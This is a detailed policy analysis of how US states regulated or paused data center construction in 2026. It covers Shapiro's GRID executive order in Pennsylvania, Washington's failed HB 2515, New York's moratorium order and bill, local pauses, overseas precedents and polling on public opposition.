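At the signing, he directed most of his anger at speculators. He described an unnamed Montgomery County developer who was "attempting to sue his way into building these data centers" and had no realistic prospect of getting power soon. WHYY identified the developer as Brian O'Neill, whose representative declined to comment.

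### What a developer promises under GRID

A developer who accepts the standards signs a consent order and agreement, a legally binding agreement with the state's Department of Environmental Protection. Breaking its terms carries penalties, according to *Governor Shapiro signs executive order on data center development* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026).

Energy is the most demanding part. Developers must build, buy or bring online the electric capacity their data center needs (Meyer, 2026, *What Shapiro’s new data center order does — and doesn’t — force developers to do*). WHYY reported that data centers could not rely on the regional grid, but a company that buys its capacity would presumably still receive power over that grid. How much this helps other customers depends on what the company buys. A new power plant adds to the supply, while a contract with an existing plant may only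 take power that somebody else was using.

A growing share of the energy must come from Pennsylvania sources that the state counts as clean, including nuclear, hydroelectric and solar power. The share starts at 10 percent and reaches 32 percent by 2035. A 300 MW campus running at full power would need 30 MW of clean power at first and 96 MW by 2035. The other 204 MW could then come from natural gas.

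The economic requirements are easy for a large company to meet. A project must bring at least $250 million in new investment and 200 construction jobs at prevailing wages. Within four years it must create 50 jobs that pay at least 125 percent of the state's average wage. CoreWeave's $6 billion project in Lancaster County, with 175 permanent jobs, would have 24 times the minimum investment and 3.5 times the minimum number of jobs. After the fourth year, the company must also pay its employees at least $1.5 million in total. That is $30,000 for each of the 50 jobs, so any company that meets the wage rule will also meet the payroll rule.

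Developers must also hold public meetings, notify affected local governments, and disclose the campus's size and power demand. They have to write a plan that limits emissions and water and energy use. How strict those limits are will depend a lot on what the department negotiates with each company.

### Is GRID compulsory?

The governor's press release, *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply with Strict Requirements* (2026), suggests that the GRID standards are mandatory. It states that the department would "only review permit applications" from developers who had made a binding commitment to GRID and received local approval. WHYY reported that developers were now required to follow the standards, and Columbia Gorge News (2026) called them legally binding requirements. Huangpu and Meyer described them as a condition for getting permits on a workable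 schedule.

Huangpu and Meyer are right that the department can consider applicants who have not signed a consent agreement. The text of the order, published by the Pennsylvania Governor's Office, has a separate paragraph on how the department should handle their applications. The law firm Morgan Lewis reads the order the same way in *Governor Shapiro issues executive order imposing new requirements for data centers* (2026), calling the process "bifurcated."

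The rules apply to data centers with a peak demand of more than 25 MW, for any state environmental permit they apply for after August 18.

| | Developer signs the agreement | Developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| When the department reviews applications | As they arrive | Only after all local approvals and any water permissions |
| When it issues permits | One at a time, after all local approvals | Only after it has received and reviewed every application |
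| State guarantees of timely decisions | Yes, once local approvals are in | No |
| Sales tax exemption | Available | Not available to new applicants |

Suppose, hypothetically, that a township takes eight months to approve a campus, and the state needs six months to review the earthmoving permit and 12 months to review the air permit. If the department starts its reviews at once, a developer who signs can have the earthmoving permit in month 8 and the air permit in month 12. A developer who refuses waits until month 8 for the reviews to begin and gets both permits in month 20, which delays the start of work by a year.

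Meyer reported that a developer who refuses and leaves out one document has to start over. The order is milder and only requires the department to hold back every permit until it has reviewed all the applications.

Taxes may be the stronger incentive. Losing the exemption could cost a $6 billion campus about $180 million. If the campus drew 300 MW and clean power cost $20 more per megawatt-hour than gas power, GRID's clean energy rule would add about $5 million a year at first and $17 million a year by 2035. The tax saving would cover that for more than ten years. This estimate leaves out the cost of securing capacity for the whole campus, which could be much larger. A company that had already arranged its own power would have little reason to refuse GRID's terms.

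Before August, developers had to accept the GRID standards only if they wanted special treatment. Now those who reject the standards are treated worse than ordinary applicants used to be.

### Local approval, secrecy and the end of Fast Track

Every large data center now needs local approval before the state will issue an environmental permit, whether or not its developer signs. Previously, a developer could get a state earthmoving permit and break ground before the township had decided on zoning. David Sanko, who heads the state association of township supervisors, told Meyer that officials can feel pressure to approve a project once work has begun.

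The new rule protects a township from a project that starts too early, but it gives the township no new power to reject one. A developer can still go to court to challenge a zoning code that excludes data centers, and a developer who won would presumably have the local approval that the order calls for. Columbia Gorge News therefore overstated the rule's effect when it described it as giving communities a veto.

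The order also took data centers out of Fast Track and barred agencies under the governor from signing nondisclosure agreements about them. Existing agreements remain in force, Meyer reported, and the ban does not cover townships or counties. The state must publish a map of every proposed data center it knows about, with current permit information. The map may be more useful than the ban to residents who learn of projects late.

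### The limits of an executive order

A governor has less control over utilities than over permits, so on electricity bills the order mainly directs Shapiro's energy lawyer to argue for new rules before the Public Utility Commission, an independent state regulator. Shapiro wants data centers to pay for their own grid connections and to lose power before other customers in an emergency, unless they have brought enough new capacity to meet all their demand. The commission could reject these proposals. WHYY reported that developers would have to pay for grid upgrades under the order, but this is certain only for those who promise it in a consent agreement.

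The order is also narrower than its language about strict guardrails suggests. It does not apply to related infrastructure that is not itself a data center, according to slides Sam Robinson, a deputy chief of staff to Shapiro, presented in September (Robinson (2026), in *DEP Update*). That appears to exclude gas plants built to power a campus, like the one at Homer City. Pennsylvania's moratorium bill, SB 1359, would have frozen such plants too. The order also does not define a "project," so a developer might try to avoid the order by dividing a campus into pieces of less than 25 MW.

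The tax condition looks like the easiest part to challenge in court. The legislature wrote the terms of the exemption and did not pass the changes Shapiro asked for. He then told the Department of Revenue to add them to its guidelines. A company that met every condition in the statute could argue that the department has no power to add another. Shapiro answered "without question" when asked whether he had the authority to issue the order, but the order has a clause that keeps the rest in force if a court strikes down one part.

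Residents cannot sue the state for failing to follow the order, because it creates no legally enforceable rights. A future governor could cancel it with a signature, although any consent agreements would probably still bind the companies that signed them.

### Why Shapiro did not choose a pause

Sam Robinson explained the administration's thinking to a state board in August. He said siting should remain a local decision, but the state did not want to declare all of Pennsylvania off limits to data centers. He said a data center might make sense in parts of the state with one house per square mile, and that "nobody would care."

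He is probably right that some sites would bother few people, but he assumes that local governments have more control than the state gives them. A township cannot ban data centers or pause applications while it writes rules, and the order does not change that. If the administration wants local governments to decide, the bills that would let municipalities pause applications for 180 days or 18 months would serve that goal better than the order alone.

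The administration also argues that the order will discourage speculation. The state had received permit applications for only 20 of the more than 100 data centers reportedly planned. Five of those 20 had all the permits they needed, but only for their first phase. Higher standards may well deter some of the rest. But they don't stop a developer from announcing a project, asking a utility for power or filing plans with a township, which is when most residents first hear of it.

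Environmental groups disagreed about the order. Michael Zimmerman of the Environmental Defense Fund, a national group, wrote in EDF's *Statement* that Pennsylvania could have the economic benefits without higher bills or more pollution. The clean energy group Vote Solar also approved, writing in *PA Executive Order Signals Progress on Data Center Accountability* (2026) that the order built on HB 1834, a bill that had passed the House and stalled in the Senate. Karen Feridun and others at the October rally thought the order fell far short.

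The industry's complaint that Shapiro changed the rules midway is partly fair. Developers keep the permits and tax exemptions they already have. But a company with permits for its first phase must apply under the new rules for the second, and companies that had counted on Fast Track suddenly lost it. Amazon has the best reason to feel misled, because Shapiro had promised it faster permits in 2025.

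### Garrity's alternative and the election

Stacy Garrity, Shapiro's Republican opponent, was also enthusiastic about data centers at first and later became more cautious. By June 2026 she was holding listening sessions about them around the state and calling Shapiro's new position "a massive flip-flop." His campaign replied that she had long supported unregulated development.

Her standards were close to his. She wanted data centers to supply their own energy, recycle and treat their water, reach agreements with communities and stay off farmland. They disagreed mainly over the clean energy requirement, which she opposed because she wanted data centers to use Pennsylvania's natural gas. She also wanted to repeal the sales tax exemption outright, while Shapiro kept it as a reward. She cited Homer City as a good project, where she saw "a lot less contention," although environmental groups have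 appealed the gas plant's permit.

Garrity criticized GRID for being voluntary, and strictly speaking it still is. Her open-ended "pause" went further than anything Shapiro offered, but she had ruled out a three-year pause, so neither candidate supported SB 1359.

Shapiro won easily on November 3 (Couloumbis and White, *Josh Shapiro wins second term as Pennsylvania governor*, 2026). An early count gave him 62.8 percent of the vote (WHP 580, *Josh Shapiro Wins Pennsylvania Governor Race*, 2026). The result is weak evidence of how voters view data centers, since Garrity had been a long shot from the start and the two candidates had similar plans. But because Shapiro won, the executive order will probably stay in force for his second term, and a moratorium bill would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

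The House's GRID bill expired with the legislative session on November 30, so Shapiro's allies will have to start again in 2027.

### HB 2515, Washington's failed attempt at regulation

Washington tried to pass a law first. Representative Beth Doglio, a Democrat from Olympia, introduced HB 2515 in January 2026. The bill drew on the findings of Ferguson's data center workgroup and covered data centers with a contracted demand of 20 MW or more.

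The Senate energy committee's version of the bill, Washington State Legislature's *E2SHB 2515* (2026), would have required every utility serving a large data center to set special terms for it, including a contract of at least ten years, collateral, and charges that covered the full cost of service. A data center that closed early would have had to pay an exit fee.

Suppose a utility with 25,000 customers spends $50 million on a substation and lines for one data center and plans to recover the money over ten years. If the data center closes after four years, $30 million is still unpaid. The exit fee makes the data center pay that balance, which would otherwise fall to the remaining customers at $1,200 each.

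Utilities could have left out any of these terms if they explained in writing why it was not needed to protect other customers. A local utility board eager to attract data centers might have used that exception freely.

The clean energy rule was much stricter than Pennsylvania's. Beginning in 2031, new data centers would have had to certify each year that at least 80 percent of their power came from renewable or other carbon-free plants that opened in 2026 or later. A 300 MW campus running at full power would have needed at least 240 MW from these new plants. GRID would require the same campus to get 96 MW of clean power by 2035, from plants of any age.

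The bill also addressed speculative proposals. Before filing for any permit, a developer would have had to publish a report on expected energy and water use, with evidence that enough water was available. A company asking several utilities for the same power would also have had to disclose this, so that the utilities did not all plan to supply the same customer.

### Why HB 2515 failed

The House passed the bill 51–41. It died on March 2, when the Senate's budget committee, Ways and Means, declined to vote on it before a deadline (Ford, 2026, *It's lights out for WA Legislature's effort to regulate data centers*).

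Technology companies lobbied hard against it, arguing that it would add costs and that the reporting rules could expose trade secrets. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, opponents also said utilities already had the tools to charge large customers properly. Some do, as Seattle City Light showed a few months later by writing its own policy, but that does not help customers whose utility chooses not to write one.

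Lawmakers had been cutting the bill for weeks before it died. They removed a state fee on data centers' energy use that would have raised more than $30 million a year. Part of that money would have helped low-income families insulate their homes. Senator Manka Dhingra, a Democrat from Redmond, sponsored a rewrite that dropped the requirement that data centers build and rely on their own renewable energy. Senators expected her version to pass if the committee voted. An Action Network letter accused Representative Timm Ormsby, a Spokane Democrat, of trying to add a tax break for data centers in Spokane County.

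The last big argument was about heat waves and other times when the grid is short of power. One proposal would have made data centers switch to their backup generators, which mostly burn diesel. Lobbyists objected that hospitals and 911 centers depend on data centers, which cannot just turn off, but backup generators exist to keep the servers running without the grid. Pollution is a better objection, especially in a town like Quincy. The Senate energy committee had proposed a milder requirement that a data center cut as little as 2 percent of its demand (6 MW for a 300 MW campus), or pay for equal savings by other customers, without running its diesel generators more.

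### Ferguson's plan for 2027

On November 30, Ferguson stood beside Doglio and Senator Victoria Hunt in Seattle and said he wanted "the most comprehensive data center regulations in the country." According to the Washington Governor's Office, his priorities include making developers pay for the power they use so existing customers' costs do not rise. He would also end the last state tax break for new data centers.

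The plan would also require data centers to meet strict water standards, contribute to the state's clean energy goals and publish their energy and water use, Rebecca Robinson of Newsweek reported. It would bar state and local agencies from signing nondisclosure agreements about data center projects. Shapiro's ban is narrower because it does not apply to local governments. Seattle's city utility had signed such agreements.

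The two governors take opposite approaches to tax breaks. Shapiro keeps Pennsylvania's tax exemption because he needs something to offer developers who accept his standards. Ferguson can end Washington's because he wants a law that developers would have to obey with or without a tax break. In *Washington state sets its sights on data centers* (Santos, 2026), Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says ending the exemption could hurt Washington's ability to compete for projects that employ skilled tradespeople.

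Doglio and Hunt had not finished their bill by early December. Sundberg reported that the policies under discussion resembled those in HB 2515, and Doglio told Santos that the new bill would go further on reporting and transparency. The more important question is whether it will restore the 80 percent clean energy rule, and the phrase "contribute to clean energy goals" is too vague to settle it.

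Ferguson is confident it will pass. "It's getting done this year," he told Santos, adding that data center companies had joined the discussions because they could see where public opinion was going. Lawmakers will also have more time than in 2026, when the session ended in March, because the 2027 session runs from January 11 to late April. But the same companies will be lobbying, and a bill can pass after losing most of its useful provisions, as nearly happened with Dhingra's rewrite.

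Even a strong law would take a while to work. HB 2515 gave utilities until October 2026 to propose their terms and regulators another ten months to review them. If a new law followed the same schedule a year later, the terms would apply to newly opened data centers from August 2028, about 20 months after Ferguson's announcement. Existing ones would have until January 2029 or until their contracts expired or were renegotiated, whichever was later. Projects would keep getting permits in the meantime. But HB 2515 would have applied the new terms to any data center that opened in August 2027 or later, regardless of when it got its permits. The delay therefore matters less for electricity costs than for decisions about where to build.

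### Regulation, a pause, or both

Ferguson spoke at an event launching a campaign named POWER over Data Centers. The event's sponsors were the Sierra Club, Washington Conservation Action, the Northwest Energy Coalition, Climate Solutions and Front and Centered. All five groups want the state to regulate data centers, and appearing with the governor gives them a better chance of influencing the bill.

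The WA Data Center Moratorium Coalition, an alliance of more than 100 organizations, called the proposals "long overdue" but said they fell far short. Lauren Redfield, the president of Washington AI Resistance, said leaders should pause development long enough to consider its costs instead of accepting "the current bulldozing by big tech as inevitable."

Front and Centered belongs to both camps, and its political manager, Guillermo Rogel Jr., said the state needed stronger regulations alongside a moratorium. The other four sponsors' support for regulation does not necessarily mean they reject a pause, and most pause campaigners also want rules. Before HB 2515 died in March, activists supported it in an Action Network letter, calling it "a strong start."

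The main disagreement is therefore whether construction should continue while lawmakers write rules, which the groups beside Ferguson accept and the moratorium coalition opposes. Each side faces a risk. Legislators may treat a weak bill as a reason to ignore the demand for a pause, as Food & Water Watch feared in Pennsylvania. But if campaigners spend the session on a moratorium that has no sponsor, companies will face less pressure over the contents of the bill that does have a sponsor.

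### One speculative project and one well-funded project

In a hypothetical example, two developers each propose a 300 MW campus. One has an option to buy farmland but no tenant, financing or source of power. The other is a large technology company that owns its site and has a contract with a new power plant.

| | Speculative campus | Well-funded campus |
|---|---|---|
| Shapiro's order | Can still apply to the township, but gets no state permits without local approval | Signs the agreement, gets permits as each is ready and keeps the tax exemption |
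| A Washington law like HB 2515, with Ferguson's tax change | Must show it has water before applying, then post collateral for a ten-year contract | Pays the full cost of its power and sales tax on its servers, and builds |
| Three-year moratorium | Stops, and can apply again afterward | Stops, and may move to another state |

Shapiro's order affects the speculative campus late in the development process. The developer can still file plans with the township, which must pay lawyers and engineers to review them, and can sue if the zoning code leaves no room for data centers. The developer's request for power may also stay in the utility's forecast, where it can raise the regional price of capacity even if nobody builds the campus. Washington's collateral rule would test the developer's finances when the developer asked for a utility contract. The utility would learn sooner whether to plan for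 the project, though residents might still have to fight it at local hearings.

A moratorium like SB 1359 would protect the township from new applications better than either governor's plan, giving it three years of relief. But the speculative developer would lose little by waiting, apart from the cost of keeping its option on the land, and SB 1359 would not require it to have a tenant or a power supply when it came back.

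Both governors' plans would let a well-funded campus go ahead, with the company paying more of the costs it imposes on other people. That would be good for people who mainly care about electricity bills, provided the contracts are strong and regulators enforce them. A pause would block the project and its construction jobs and local taxes, even though it had met the conditions. Neighbors who dislike the campus's noise or size would get much less from the governors' plans, and people who object to AI itself would get almost nothing.

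## What happened where a pause was enacted or put to a vote?

New York appears to be the only US state with a data center moratorium in force. Governor Kathy Hochul imposed it by executive order in July 2026 and left unsigned a broader bill that the legislature had passed. Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. Many cities and counties have paused construction, but nearly all of those pauses are less than a year old. Dublin, Amsterdam and Singapore have longer records. Companies there kept building under earlier approvals or in neighboring places, and officials eventually allowed new projects under stricter conditions.

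### The bill New York's legislature passed

Campaigners in New York, like those in Pennsylvania and Washington, asked for a three-year moratorium, but the legislature passed a one-year moratorium. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie described the bill as a compromise that combined several earlier bills, according to WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026). It passed on June 4, in the final hours of the session, by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*.

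The Responsible Data Center Development Act, in the version published by the New York State Senate, would bar the state's Department of Environmental Conservation for one year from issuing permits to data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. Towns could keep approving projects, and the department could keep reviewing applications. Operators could still renew or modify existing permits. Pennsylvania's SB 1359 has the same basic threshold but a much wider freeze.

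Unlike SB 1359, the bill would require officials to investigate a long list of topics. The department would have to report on the electricity and water data centers use, the public money they receive, and their effects on farmland and health. It would also have to report noise levels at regular intervals from each site's property line out to half a mile.

One flaw in the schedule is that the pause would end a year after the bill became law, but the final report would not be due until 18 months after. Before finishing the report, the department would have to take public comments on a draft for at least 120 days and hold hearings in at least five regions. To finish before the pause ended, it would need to publish the draft by about the eighth month. If it took the full 18 months, it could issue permits for six months before publishing its final recommendations.

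Several permanent rules would not depend on the report. A developer would have to hold a public hearing in the host community at least three months before getting a state permit, and tell residents in advance how much energy and water the project would use and which tax breaks it was seeking. Data centers of 5 MW or more would have to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources starting in 2030, two-thirds starting in 2035 and 90 percent starting in 2040. By 2035, the required share would be about twice that under Shapiro's GRID standards.

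The bill would also have New York's utility regulator adjust rates every year so that large data centers paid for any increase in electricity prices they caused. The companies would probably dispute any estimate of that increase. Pennsylvania could not simply copy the idea, because it shares PJM's prices with other states. New York's utilities would have until June 1, 2030, to put the new rates fully into effect, long after a one-year pause had ended.

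### Why Hochul issued an order instead

Hochul had said municipalities should decide the issue, and there were doubts about whether she would sign the bill, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. On July 14, Hochul, who was running for reelection, signed Executive Order No. 62 instead of the bill. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2026) reported that a member of her staff called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while negotiations with the legislature continued.

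The order is narrower than the bill in most respects (DLA Piper, *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York*, 2026).

| | Hochul's order | The legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since July 14 | Passed but not signed |
| Threshold | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| What stops | State environmental permits that involve official discretion | All permits from the Department of Environmental Conservation |
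| When the pause ends | When the state finishes an environmental study | After one year |
| Projects that can continue | Those with a complete application before July 14 | Those under construction when the law takes effect |
| Local approvals | Continue | Continue |

The order is stricter than the bill for some projects already under construction. If construction of a 300 MW campus was already under way in July but the developer had not completed an application for one of the required state permits, the order holds up that permit, while the bill would exempt the whole campus. The order does not affect a 40 MW project, but the bill would stop it for a year.

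Foley & Lardner found no fixed deadline in the order, although Hochul said the pause would last "up to one year" and Quartz (2026) reported the same limit. The permits stay on hold until the Department of Public Service completes a statewide study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities, so a late study would presumably mean a longer pause. The order is therefore closer to what Washington's campaigners demanded on October 4, a halt until the state had rules, than to the fixed three years they asked for later. Unlike the October 4 demand, though, it would let New York resume issuing permits once the study was finished, even if the state had not yet turned the findings into rules.

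The order also gave a state agency 60 days to write guidance for towns that negotiate benefits with developers, and gave the Department of Public Service 60 days to form a working group on who pays for grid upgrades. The department must also consider making data centers pay some costs upfront and contribute to an insurance pool. Cole Jermyn, an attorney at the Environmental Defense Fund, told Inside Climate News that the order's impact would depend on this later work by regulators.

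### How much the New York pause has stopped

New York had four hyperscale data centers operating and applications pending for 39 more when Hochul signed the order, according to Inside Climate News. The state is a small market so far. The New York–New Jersey area had 657 MW of data centers in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 MW in Virginia.

The order cites nearly 12,000 MW of data center requests waiting for a grid connection in May 2026, about 18 times the capacity operating in the New York–New Jersey area. More than 8,000 MW of those requests arrived in 2025. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* describes the total as covering all large electricity users, so the data centers' share may be smaller. Some of the New York projects are also presumably speculative, as in Pennsylvania.

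It is too early to know whether serious developers will wait or leave. Mark McManus, who heads a national union of plumbers and pipefitters, said a "shortsighted moratorium" only killed good union jobs. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch welcomed the order but told Inside Climate News that the state would probably need a longer pause, close to the three years his group had first proposed. Given that comment, developers could reasonably doubt that permits will resume in July 2027.

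The bill was still pending in early December. Lawmakers thought Hochul's order did not go far enough, and many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted her to sign the stronger bill, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). The law firm Hodgson Russ had predicted that she would veto it by the end of the year. The legislature could in theory override a veto, which takes 42 votes in the Senate and 100 in the Assembly. The bill had passed with 44 and 102, so its supporters could lose only two votes in each house, and New York's legislature rarely overrides a governor.

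### Maine's veto and the other state bills

Maine nearly enacted the first statewide moratorium. In April 2026, its legislature approved an 18-month pause on large data centers, which would have blocked permits until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill. She objected that it would have stopped a proposed data center in a town that had struggled since its mill closed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The project had strong local support, and the bill did not exempt it.

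An exemption like New York's, for projects already under construction, might not have helped the Maine project, which was only a proposal. Lawmakers would have had to exempt it by name or let any project with local approval continue, which would have weakened the pause.

Pennsylvania could have the same argument over Homer City. Supporters of SB 1359 will probably have to decide whether to exempt such places before they can win over lawmakers from former industrial towns.

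The Inquirer reported in July that legislators had proposed moratoriums in at least a dozen states. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) counts at least 15 states that have considered a pause, and Data Center Watch counted 14 legislatures with bills to restrict data centers in some way. Only the New York and Maine legislatures are known to have passed a moratorium. The responses of those states' governors suggest that a majority in both chambers is not enough without the governor's support, which campaigners in Washington and Pennsylvania do not have.

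### Local pauses in Maryland

Local governments in Maryland have gone further than those in most states. Baltimore passed a six-month moratorium in May 2026. Harford County, northeast of Baltimore, passed an indefinite ban in June, and Prince George's and Montgomery counties, both next to Washington, DC, passed moratoriums in July. By late August, about a dozen of the state's 23 counties had some kind of temporary halt, according to Food & Water Watch's *60+ MD Groups Urge Moore, Legislature to Pass Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

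These pauses did not satisfy campaigners. 64 groups wrote to Governor Wes Moore and the legislature on August 27 asking for a statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centers. They wanted lawmakers to commit to one before the next session opens on January 13, 2027. One organizer complained that companies were pushing data centers into communities while the legislature was out of session.

Baltimore's six-month pause was due to end in November unless the city extended it. Nobody appears to have tracked whether developers dropped their Maryland projects, waited, or moved them to counties without a pause. Moving a project within the state would make little difference to electricity bills, because all of Maryland's large utilities buy capacity in PJM's auctions.

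### Local pauses elsewhere

Brookings counted at least 100 localities across the country that had approved pauses by late July. According to activists quoted in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center backlash that’s uniting America*, they include places with very different politics, such as New Orleans, 13 counties in Indiana, and 25 local and tribal governments in North Carolina.

Moratoriums often come too late to affect projects that have already been approved, as happened in Box Elder County, Utah. In April 2026, residents learned that the investor Kevin O'Leary wanted to build a huge data center near the Great Salt Lake and that county commissioners would vote on it within days. About 180 people protested, and the commissioners postponed the vote by a week. Some 1,100 people attended the second meeting, at the county fairgrounds. The commissioners approved the project anyway, and some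 of them said the law left them no choice. On June 10, they adopted a six-month moratorium, which did not affect O'Leary's project.

Seattle and Cle Elum had the same difficulty. A statewide moratorium would have it too, unless lawmakers froze pending applications, as SB 1359 would.

### The ballot measures of November 3

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, by CNBC's count, and opponents of data centers won nearly all of them. Capital B, a nonprofit news outlet, reported that month that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

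The measures would restrict construction in various ways, so the result does not amount to 40 votes for a moratorium. They were also local, and measures like these tend to reach the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute. A town that expects a data center campus nearby may vote differently from a state where most people don't live near one.

Still, winning almost everywhere is stronger evidence of public support than a rally or a petition, because people who stayed away from the public meetings also voted. But in Pennsylvania, even a unanimous local vote would not give a township the power to pause applications.

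### Dublin: growth continued under old agreements

Ireland restricted data centers' connections to the grid rather than their construction. In November 2021, its energy regulator, worried about power shortages, told grid operators to judge data centers by whether they were outside congested areas, could generate their own power, and could cut their use when supply was short. This effectively halted new connections around Dublin, where most of the country's data centers are. EirGrid, the national grid operator, expected the halt to last until about 2028.

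Data centers in Ireland kept using more electricity. Their share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. Companies already had agreements for far more power than they were using, and they kept adding servers. Some developers who could not get a grid connection planned to burn gas on site, much as Homer City's owner intends to.

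In December 2025 the regulator adopted a policy that allows more connections. A new data center must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match its demand. After a transition period of several years, it must also cover 80 percent of its yearly use with new Irish renewable power. Those terms are tougher than Shapiro's and close to those Washington's HB 2515 would have set.

### Amsterdam: one year, then a cap

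In July 2019, Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centers because they were taking up scarce land and straining the grid. The halt lasted about a year. Amsterdam then limited data centers to certain zones, set an efficiency standard, and capped their growth at 670 MVA through 2030. Building resumed within those limits, which were not especially tight, since the cap allowed almost twice the capacity of the five data centers that caused alarm in Seattle.

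In 2022, the Dutch government restricted hyperscale data centers nationally after a dispute over a campus that Meta wanted to build in the farm town of Zeewolde.

### Singapore: building moved across the border

Singapore's government stopped approving new data centers in 2019. The country had little land, and by 2020 data centers were using about 7 percent of its electricity. The government lifted the pause in January 2022 but kept limiting new capacity. That July it invited companies with highly efficient designs to compete for a small amount, and a year later it chose four winners, who shared about 80 MW. In 2024, when Singapore had about 1,400 MW in operation, the government announced plans for at least 300 MW more.

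Much of the demand went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Johor became one of Southeast Asia's fastest-growing data center markets. It had cheaper land and power, so it would have attracted some of these projects anyway, but the pause gave companies that wanted to be near Singapore a strong reason to look first in Johor.

### How far these places are a guide to an American state

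A pause in one American state would probably push more building elsewhere than Singapore's did, except where a project depends on something local, like Quincy's hydropower or Berwick's nuclear plant. Many developers left Singapore even though they had to deal with another country's laws, currency and power company. Moving from Pennsylvania to Ohio is much easier because the developer stays in the same country and often on the same grid. Companies also wanted to be in Singapore and Amsterdam because so many customers and internet cables are there. Campuses that train AI models can move more freely because they have less need to be near their users.

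Dublin's experience is more relevant to how a pause would affect electricity demand. If a state exempts projects that are already approved, electricity use can keep rising for years. SB 1359 would exempt fewer projects than Ireland did, because it would also stop any campus that still needed even one permit. But existing data centers could still use more of the power they had already contracted for.

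The cases also offer evidence on how long a pause needs to be. Amsterdam wrote its zoning policy in about a year, roughly the schedule Seattle has set itself. Singapore took about three years to invite new applications and another year to choose the winners. Campaigners could cite Singapore to support a 36-month pause, although choosing a few projects to allow was harder than writing conditions that any developer can meet, as a state legislature would do. An American state would also have to work with separate utilities, regulators and local governments, which could take longer than in either place.

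### Is a pause a substitute for oversight?

Brookings argued in July that pauses may quiet a community's resistance for a while but will not slow the national data center boom or reduce demand for computing power. In its view, a moratorium works only if officials use the time to gather data, make companies disclose more, and bring residents and developers together. It also wants enforceable protection for ratepayers, since companies' pledges to cover their own costs are voluntary. It warns that broadly written bans could damage the digital economy.

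The overseas cases mostly support the claim about growth. Data centers kept expanding in Ireland, and Singapore's demand moved elsewhere. But campaigners want more than to slow the national boom. If a campus planned for Archbald went to Ohio instead, residents who feared its noise and generators would get what they asked for, though their electricity bills might be no lower.

Brookings is also right that the work done during a pause matters more than the pause. Amsterdam and Singapore ended their pauses with new rules. New York has ordered a study, while SB 1359, which requires none, is the clearest example of what Brookings warns against.

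The argument is weaker where it treats a pause and regulation as alternatives. New York's legislature passed both in one bill, with more than 70 percent of the votes cast in each house. In Washington, where lawmakers tried regulation alone, HB 2515 never reached the Senate floor. New York's bill still needs the governor's signature, and two states are too few to show that adding a moratorium makes rules easier to pass. But they suggest that lawmakers can seek a pause without losing the chance to pass rules.

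A pause can also strengthen community benefit agreements, one of Brookings' own recommendations, in which a developer promises money or improvements to the town that hosts it. If a Pennsylvania township could make a developer wait, a developer in a hurry would have more reason to make a generous offer.

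## How much public support does a pause have, and how much of it is about AI itself?

Most Pennsylvanians oppose a data center near their homes, and a somewhat smaller majority oppose building more in the state. A majority would probably accept a temporary statewide pause, but no pollster appears to have asked them a yes-or-no question about one. Opinion in Washington is harder to judge because the latest statewide poll predates the Seattle dispute. Distrust of AI motivates many organizers, especially in Washington, but it doesn't explain why opposition grew so quickly in 2026.

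### Opposition to a data center nearby

From July 9 to 13, 2026, pollsters asked 895 registered Pennsylvania voters, "Would you support or oppose building an AI data center in your community?" Seventy-four percent were opposed, up from 68 percent in February, and 16 percent were in favor, according to Quinnipiac University's *44% of Voters Say They Are Financially Worse Off* (2026). Majorities of Democrats (82 percent), independents (77 percent) and Republicans (64 percent) were opposed.

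Campaigners quickly used the result to argue for a statewide moratorium, as in Food & Water Watch's *New Polling Finds Majority of Pennsylvanians Oppose Data Centers* (2026). The result only weakly supports that argument, because someone who opposes a data center next door may be happy to see it built in another county.

Opposition is also rising nationally. A survey of 1,320 adult citizens in June and July found 61 percent against new data centers in their area and 14 percent in favor, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Opposition had been 49 percent in February and March. Gallup found 71 percent opposed in March, according to Jones's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026). Much of the gap between Gallup's 71 percent and Annenberg's 49 percent is probably because Gallup offered only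 degrees of support and opposition, while Annenberg let people say they were neither for nor against.

By contrast, a national survey of nearly 7,000 Americans by Milltown Partners, a firm that advises AI labs, found 38 percent in favor of a data center near their home and 34 percent opposed, according to Axios' *Seattle data center ban mirrors wider AI backlash* (2026). That result suits the firm's clients, but the same survey also found that 49 percent supported a moratorium and only 16 percent opposed it.

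### Opposition to building anywhere

Pennsylvania Republicans are more favorable to data centers when the question isn't about their own community, and many apparently want the country to build them somewhere else. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer, The New York Times and Siena University asked 760 likely Pennsylvania voters about building AI data centers in the United States. Overall, 62 percent opposed construction and 33 percent favored it, but Republicans favored it by 51 to 42 percent, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Buried in New PA Poll* (2026).

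Some voters want data centers in Pennsylvania. Steven Keenan, a Republican from Ridley Township, said he wanted the state to lead because the country was in a race with other countries, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026). Voters under 30 are the most opposed, at 83 percent.

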